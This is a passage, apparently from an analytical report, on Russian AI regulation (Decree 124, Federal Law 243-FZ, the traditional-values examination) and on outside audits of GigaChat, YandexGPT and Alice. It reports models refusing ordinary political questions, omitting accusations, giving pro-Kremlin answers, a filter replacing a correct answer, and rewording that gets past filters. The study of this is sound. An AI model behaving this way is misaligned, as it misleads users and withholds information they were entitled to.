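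Yandex could therefore not satisfy everyone. Alice offended Medvedev and Fadeyev if it refused to answer, and Ashmanov if it gave both sides, one of which was the account for which Yashin had gone to prison. Giving only the official version would have satisfied the officials, but Yandex would have had to know that version on every subject and make the model repeat it consistently, which language models do not reliably do.

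The number of users makes this worse. If one in a hundred of Alice's 66 million monthly users asked it one question about the war each month, and the model got only one answer in a thousand badly wrong, it would still give 660 bad answers a month. A user could send any of them to a prosecutor. The company might face some ridicule for a refusal, but it could lose the product over a single bad answer, so Krainov's choice was reasonable even though it made Alice worse. The choice was more about the company's safety than the users', so a high refusal rate on such subjects is weak evidence that a company is cautious about AI in general.

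### The strategy of 2024

Three months before that quarrel, Putin had updated the national AI strategy through Decree 124 of 15 February 2024 to take account of ChatGPT and its rivals. He had approved the original strategy, which runs to 2030, in the decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). Decree 124 defines large generative models as those that can interpret and create text, images, video and similar data at a level comparable to or above human intellectual work. It describes strong AI as able to perform varied tasks, interact with people and adapt to changing conditions without human help.

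The strategy sets numerical targets for 2030, with 2022 as the starting point:

- The combined power of Russia's AI supercomputers should grow from 0.073 to at least 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second), almost fourteen times as much.
- The share of priority industries that are highly ready to adopt AI should rise from 12% to 95%.
- The share of workers who can use AI should rise from 5% to 80%.
- The share of citizens who trust AI should rise from 55% to 80%.

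The last target, for trust in AI, is an odd one for safety. Trust is useful only if the systems deserve it, and a government can raise it by advertising as well as by making AI more reliable. The strategy also describes "trusted" AI technologies, which meet security standards, follow principles of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics, and rule out harm to people or damage to the interests of society and the state. It lists restrictions imposed by "unfriendly" states among the obstacles to Russian AI, which is reasonable given the chip shortage.

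All this binds the government, not the developers. The 2019 decree orders the government to report to the president every year on the strategy's progress and to set aside money for it in each federal budget up to 2030. No company breaks the law by releasing a model that falls short of the definition of trusted AI. Putin's related instruction of January 2024 also went to the government. According to TASS's *Putin instructs to develop big generative AI models for economy*, he told it to provide for developing large generative models and for a practical way of introducing them in key industries.

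### From a broad bill to a narrow law

In November 2025 Putin called for Russia to develop its own generative AI, and on 26 February 2026 he created a presidential commission on the development of AI technologies. Its stated purpose is to make state policy on creating and introducing AI more efficient, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026), and does not include safety.

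The first draft of an AI law appeared on 18 March. It covered the development, introduction and use of AI systems throughout Russia, as the law firm BGP's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) explains. The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation criticised it, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

By June officials had cut the bill to 13 articles and dropped smaller models from it. ServerNews' *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили* (2026) reports that they also removed compulsory labelling of AI-generated content, stricter liability for the owners of AI services, and the category of "trusted" models for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The trusted category came closest to giving the strategy's idea of safe AI legal force. The stated reason for dropping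 it was that two security agencies, the FSB and the technical control service FSTEC, already set requirements for software in critical infrastructure. Those requirements may cover ordinary software security, such as protection against hacking, but it is less clear that rules written for conventional programs would catch a model that gives harmful advice or acts on a mistaken goal.

The government submitted the bill on 25 June 2026. The Duma passed it in three readings on 7 and 8 July, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. Putin signed it, and it was published as Federal Law 243-FZ on 26 July, as Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) and other agencies reported. Denuo describes the text the Duma adopted as a framework that mainly acts as an incentive to developers.

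The law applies to "large foundation models". A model qualifies if it performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level, serves as a basis for other software, handles many different tasks and has at least one billion parameters. The 2024 strategy had already used the same threshold. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples.

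One billion parameters is a low threshold. A model that size could run on a phone, while GigaChat 4 is about 700 times as large. The threshold separates language models from simpler software, but it can't single out the few models that might be dangerous. The Duma committee responsible for the bill wanted the criterion clarified, but the Duma left it unchanged.

### Sovereign and national models

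Most of the law's obligations concern two statuses that a developer can seek, and Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions. For either status, the developer must be a Russian legal entity in which the state, or a Russian citizen without a second citizenship, controls more than half the votes. The model must use Russian-owned data centres inside the country both to answer users' requests and to store data. It must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

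For a *sovereign model*, a Russian developer must also carry out every stage of development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A *national model* may contain foreign components, even another company's large model, if they have an open licence. The Russian developer must still determine and modify the model's essential characteristics, and the government will decide which characteristics are essential.

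These rules bear on the quarrel between Gref and Yandex over Qwen. A model that a Russian company built on an open version of Qwen could not be sovereign, but it could be national and have access to state support. If the examiners accept Sber's claim that it trained GigaChat from scratch, the model would be in the higher category, sovereign. Sber also easily meets the ownership condition because the state controls it. Yandex belongs to a group of investors, so its eligibility may depend on how officials add up their votes.

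Neither definition, as Pepeliaev Group gives it, specifies where the chips must come from. A sovereign model can run on Nvidia processors if a Russian company owns the data centre. A model run from Kazakhstan would not qualify, although Putin has allowed companies to use data centres abroad. Companies short of computing power may have to choose between using foreign data centres and having their models qualify.

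From 1 March 2027, developers of sovereign and national models must take organisational and technical measures to keep the model secure, set rules for operating it, and maintain documentation detailed enough to assess whether it is safe to use. This is the law's most direct safety requirement. The law doesn't name any tests that the documentation must report, but the requirement could become a serious one if the government specified them. These duties don't apply to developers that seek neither status.

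### The examination in values

The government has been more specific about values. The phrase in the law matches the title of Decree No. 809 of 9 November 2022, on preserving and strengthening "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The decree's list includes patriotism, a strong family, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material, but also human rights and freedoms. It is hard to test a model against this list because the items are vague and sometimes conflict.

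On 30 November 2026 the television channel TV Rain found the Digital Development Ministry's draft rules for the check on the government's website. According to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, will examine the models at the federal budget's expense. The procedure would work roughly like this:

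1. The developer discloses the model's architecture and number of parameters, and confirms that its servers are in Russia.
2. It gives the institute unlimited access to the model's API.
3. The institute puts test tasks to the model and compares the answers with reference data, partly with the help of other neural networks trained as evaluators.

A state institute is more independent of Sber than MERA's organisers are, and unlimited access would let it ask far more questions than ruHHH contains. But through an API, the institute would test the model together with any filter the developer has placed in front of it. GigaChat could pass because its filter catches the wrong answers, and the certificate would then mean little for the open version, which has no such filter. The draft also provides for updating and publishing the test tasks at most once a year. Reusing published tasks would create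 the same problem as ruHHH's public answers.

How the institute treats refusals will matter even more. If it counts a refusal as compliant, the examination will reward the evasiveness that Medvedev and Fadeyev complained about. If it counts a refusal as a failure, developers will have to make their models give definite answers on subjects such as Bucha, and the reference answers will show them what those answers should be. Yandex would then at least not have to guess which answer the authorities want. But the models would also come closer to Ashmanov's single answer, and users would find this harder to notice than a refusal, which shows that something is missing.

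As TV Rain describes them, the rules contain no separate test for dangerous capabilities. The part of the examination that covers the law could include requests for bomb-making instructions, since helping someone make a bomb is illegal in Russia. But the rules don't require the institute to measure whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or escape its operators' control.

This fits Putin's use of the word safety. At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, he said that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly suggests them to millions of people, and that Russia therefore had to control the "safety, quality and behaviour" of its own models. He called this a matter of the sovereignty of "our thinking", according to Коммерсантъ's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026). Коммерсантъ reported the same evening that he also warned that foreigners might switch a system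 off with the press of a button or secretly use it for their own ends.

The worry about imported values has some basis, since GigaChat-Max preferred unlabelled American accounts in AIRI's bias study. But through the values check, the state asks for models that lean the other way, when it could ask for more balanced ones.

### What a certificate is worth

The check is formally voluntary. A positive result can lead to state support, including public procurement, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). The support may be money, property or guarantees. Developers of certified models may also train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible.

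From March 2027, however, the government can also decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expect it to begin with state information systems, and they warn that the list could grow. The government needs the Bank of Russia's agreement to restrict banks and other financial firms. A developer that declined the examination would then lose the customers covered by the restriction, which Sber, with its state clients, could hardly accept. Foreign models remain legal where the restriction doesn't apply, though a company that enters personal data into them may break a separate law that requires such data to be kept in Russia.

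Little of this is in force yet. Only the general organisational provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and the two statuses do not exist in practice until 1 March 2027, so the press is using the term loosely when it already calls a model "sovereign". sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) explains that if an information system already uses another model by that date, its owner can keep the model until 1 September 2032, provided the data stay in Russia. The ministry published detailed draft rules for discussion on 27 November, and an expert told BFM.ru the same day that the bureaucracy could slow Russian models down. The law provides for liability, but sl.legal found no specific penalties for breaking it. Developers currently face much more risk from a model's answer about the army than from poor safety documentation.

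## What do the models say when outsiders test them?

When Belgian researchers asked models from late 2024 about political figures, GigaChat and YandexGPT refused far more often than foreign models. A developer that could lose its product over one bad answer has good reason to make its chatbot avoid politics, at least in Russian. But in an audit published in January 2026, Alice refused most questions about the war in Ukraine in English and answered all of them in Russian, usually with the Kremlin's version.

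### Asking about 2,371 political figures

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, Ghent University, 2025) compared 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia. The researchers took an existing collection of answers about well-known people and kept those about 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists, political scientists and military figures. The prompt was always "Tell me about" followed by a name. Each model answered in whichever of the six official UN languages it supports, which meant English and Russian for GigaChat and four languages for YandexGPT. This gave 66 combinations of model and language, and 156,486 answers.

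Another language model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia page. It classed 8.8% of the answers as describing someone else, and the researchers set these aside as hallucinations. It classed 3.3% as refusals. GigaChat and YandexGPT gave 9% of the answers but, based on the published rates, more than half of the refusals.

The researchers sorted refusals into three types to see where in the system they came from. In an error refusal, the service returns an error message instead of an answer. In a canned refusal, the service gives the same fixed text in reply to many different prompts. For example, when asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former American president, YandexGPT replied that many websites have information on this topic and linked to Yandex's search page. Error and canned refusals suggest that a filter outside the model checks the question or the answer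 and blocks it. All other refusals count as generated, meaning that the model words them itself, which suggests that they result from post-training.

GigaChat and YandexGPT gave no error refusals. They differed greatly in how often they gave the other two types:

| Model and prompts | All refusals | Canned | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat, in Russian | 33.5% | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| GigaChat, in English | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
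| GigaChat, about Russian-born people | 38.1% | 37.7% | 0.4% |
| GigaChat, about US-born people | 16.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| YandexGPT, in Russian | 27.0% | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| YandexGPT, in Spanish | 26.1% | 21.2% | 4.9% |
| YandexGPT, about Russian-born people | 30.5% | 23.4% | 7.2% |
| YandexGPT, about people born in Latin America | 16.7% | 2.7% | 14.0% |

When asked in Russian, GigaChat refused to describe about 790 of the 2,371 people, or a third, while no foreign model refused more than 3.4%. Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals were canned messages. The model itself, GigaChat Max Preview, hardly ever declined, so those refusals probably came from Sber's API filter. The birthplace figures combine the languages, so GigaChat probably refused to describe well over 38.1% of Russian-born people when asked in Russian.

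Russian speech law explains only part of this. GigaChat also refused to describe 28.8% of African-born figures, few of whom probably had much to do with the Russian army. A crude filter that blocks many kinds of political subject would explain that refusal rate better than a list of people the Kremlin dislikes.

YandexGPT's refusals are harder to interpret. The researchers tested YandexGPT 4 Lite, the lighter version. An answer that the model has no information about a person can count as a generated refusal. Many of YandexGPT's generated refusals may be of this kind, because it gave them for 14.0% of people born in Latin America but only 2.9% of those born in the United States, about whom a Russian model is likely to have more information. Its canned refusals were most common for Russian-born people, so the filter seems to account for its extra refusals about them.

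The share of generated refusals was 23% in Russian and 5–7% in the other languages. Gaps in the model's knowledge alone don't explain the difference, because they should not be larger in its main language. Yandex may have trained the model, mainly in Russian, to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, which would be to the company's credit.

Noels and colleagues think the Russian companies may have adapted their moderation to a domestic audience. This explanation fits GigaChat well but YandexGPT less well, because YandexGPT refused almost as often in Spanish as in Russian, and almost as often about people from Asian countries other than China (28.2%) as about Russians. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate refusals caused by filters from those caused by gaps in a model's knowledge or by the API.

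Res Publica drew a much bolder conclusion from the study in its polemic against Yandex, writing that the two Russian models show "the highest level of political censorship in the world". They did have the highest refusal rates of the 14 models, well above those of the three Chinese ones. But the researchers asked a small selection of models only one kind of question, and they used the word "censorship" loosely, without requiring intent. Ranking models by refusals also favours those that answer but leave out awkward facts. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, refused no questions about Chinese-born figures, but its English answers left out widely mentioned accusations against three of the nine whom most models linked to a crime.

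### What the models leave out

Noels and colleagues call such omissions soft censorship. To find them, they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash check every description against lists of international crimes, human rights and UN development goals. For each item, Gemini judged whether the description presented the person as having advanced it, harmed it, both or neither. If at least 80% of the models with a valid description of the person mentioned the same thing, such as an accusation of war crimes, the researchers counted its omission by any other model as soft censorship.

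In English, the models agreed in this way on at least one criminal accusation for each of 47 Russian-born people. YandexGPT left out such an accusation for one of them, GigaChat and Claude for four each, and OpenAI's GPT-4o for eleven. At face value, GPT-4o was more protective of Russian reputations than either Russian model.

The method is too weak to support that conclusion. YandexGPT's low figure may partly reflect its refusals, because a model can't omit an accusation from a description it refuses to give. The results also depend on which models are compared. Nine of the 14 come from neither Russia nor China, and the researchers warn that a mostly Western consensus may exaggerate omissions by other models. The method can also miss omissions. If all 14 models described a person and only the two Russian and three Chinese models left out an accusation, 64% would mention it. That is below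 the 80% threshold, so none of the five omissions would count.

Noels and colleagues did not control for answer length either. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to leave out the most across all regions and gave the shortest answers, according to the appendix to the paper's first version. GigaChat's answers were about twice as long as YandexGPT's, so they had room to include more. Soft censorship remains a serious possibility in Russian models, but these results are poor evidence for or against it.

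### Telling political refusals from safety refusals

Asking who a politician is carries no obvious danger, so most of GigaChat's canned refusals are unlikely to be safety measures in the ordinary sense. But a company might reasonably worry that its model will generate false claims that a living person committed crimes. Two newer papers offer ways to tell political refusals from those made for other reasons.

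Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. They based half on tweets that had disappeared from Twitter in five countries, including Russia, because they broke its rules or a government objected to them. The other half began as prompts that are sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. For every prompt they also made a harmless version that only asks whether the model can answer questions about the topic. Let *R*ᵣ be the share of the original prompts that a model refuses completely, and *R*꜀ the share of the harmless ones. They then define

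*S* = 1 − *R*꜀ / *R*ᵣ

A model that refused 40% of the original prompts and 10% of the harmless ones would have an *S* of 0.75, because its refusal rate fell by three-quarters. Yadav and colleagues count refusals of the harmless prompts as censorship, reasoning that only the topic could have triggered them. They found some censorship in most of the seven models they tested, none of which was Russian. Their measure could miss a chatbot that agrees to discuss a topic but then refuses every real question about it.

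They also tried erasing the political content from a model's internal representation of the prompt, to see whether it would refuse less often. Researchers could run this test on Sber's open models, because their parameters are public. But the test would not detect a filter outside the model, and nearly all of GigaChat's refusals seem to have come from outside the model.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for help with political activities, changing only where the activity took place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when it was in China than when it was in a foreign or fictional country. General caution alone would not explain this difference. The models were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organise than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the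 government.

The ten models came from American and Chinese developers and the open-weight community, but the same design would work well for GigaChat. A tester could ask it to write the same leaflet for rallies in Moscow, Madrid and an invented city. This would be better evidence than the Ghent comparison by birthplace, because Russian-born and American-born politicians differ in many ways besides birthplace. Liu and colleagues also found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around by rewording a request, so GigaChat's high refusal rate doesn't show that its filter is robust.

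### Alice on the war in Ukraine

The Ghent researchers asked about people, so they did not directly test what Russian chatbots say about the war. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes an EU-funded audit that did. The Policy Genome project, which Samokhodskyi runs, published the audit in January 2026. He put seven questions to Alice, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Ukrainian and Russian, for 126 combinations. Each question concerned a theme of Russian disinformation, such as whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre or had secret bioweapon laboratories.

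Alice was asked seven questions in each language. In Russian, it refused none and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its answers (86%). In English, it refused six. Nilsson-Julien reported for Euronews in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that in Ukrainian it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86–95% of their questions accurately and endorsed no propaganda outright.

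 In 5–19% of cases, these four presented established facts as a matter of perspective, which Samokhodskyi criticises as false balance.

Samokhodskyi also recorded his screen while asking Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre had been staged. Alice began by answering correctly that Russian forces were responsible, but seconds later a refusal replaced the answer. Chatbots usually display text as the model produces it, so a filter that checks the text late can remove words the user has already seen. The recording is more direct evidence of a filter than the Ghent results because it shows the blocked answer as well as the refusal.

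In *I tested Russia's AI*, an opinion piece for the Kyiv Independent, Samokhodskyi concludes that Alice "knows the truth" and "is programmed to hide it". The recording supports this for one answer in English, but it doesn't explain the Russian answers, which no filter replaced. Yandex may have trained Alice to give them, or the model may have learned them from Russian-language text, much of which repeats the official line. DeepSeek also used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones, which suggests that language alone has some effect. Alice did so three times as often, so language probably isn't the whole explanation. On the methodology page of the audit, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, Samokhodskyi is more careful and writes that the aim is not to prove intent or infer causes.

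Seven questions are also very few. Even in a random sample, six out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to more than 99%, and Samokhodskyi chose subjects on which Russian propaganda has a well-known position. The 86% therefore can't be applied to everything Alice says about the war, let alone about politics in general. He tested Alice together with its filters, not YandexGPT alone, and he did not test GigaChat.

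### From silence to the official version?

The officials who complained about Alice in May 2024 objected that it didn't answer questions. In the 2026 audit, Alice answered every question in Russian. This change could mean that Yandex gave in and taught Alice the official version, but it does not prove it.

This may be true, but nobody has asked both versions the same questions. The 2024 complaints were anecdotes, without a fixed list of questions or a count of attempts, while Samokhodskyi asked about specific propaganda claims. A filter might block an open question about Bucha but allow one about whether the massacre was staged, especially if the model's answer is yes. Yandex had also replaced the model behind Alice in the meantime, so new training data, a better search function or a political decision could explain a change in behaviour.

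In the Ghent results, YandexGPT 4 Lite, from October 2024, refused more often in Russian than in English, while in the audit Alice refused more often in English. A change of policy could explain this, but differences between the products and the questions could explain it just as easily.

On 21 July 2026 Russia Matters, an American research project, asked chatbots from five countries the same nine questions about the war in Ukraine. Alice, Claude and the French company Mistral's chatbot all dated its start to 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion. Alice's answer was no more evasive than those of its Western rivals, though many Ukrainians would date the war to 2014.

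### GigaChat without its filter

Testers can avoid Sber's API filter by running an open GigaChat model themselves. *Iva's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a quick test of this kind on the 702-billion-parameter preview of GigaChat 3. Claude wrote 21 questions that are politically sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine, and helped to analyse the answers.

In English, GigaChat refused two questions and gave no answers biased toward Russia. In Russian, it refused three and gave three biased answers. Iva concluded that GigaChat had some pro-Russian bias, but much less than the pro-government bias of Alibaba's Qwen, which appeared in 19 of 21 answers about China in both English and Chinese. The conclusion about GigaChat may still be too strong, because GPT-4o also gave three pro-Russian answers to the same questions in Russian.

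The test is small and informal, and a different judge might have classed some answers differently. But the unfiltered model answered 18 of the 21 questions in Russian, even though they were much more provocative than "Tell me about" and a name. That fits the Ghent finding that GigaChat's refusals were almost all canned text.

The questions from Iva, the Ghent study and the Policy Genome audit were all political. None of these testers asked a Russian model for help with a weapon, a poison or a cyberattack, so their tests, like ruHHH, don't show how a model handles such requests. A model that answers freely about Bucha could handle them carefully or carelessly.
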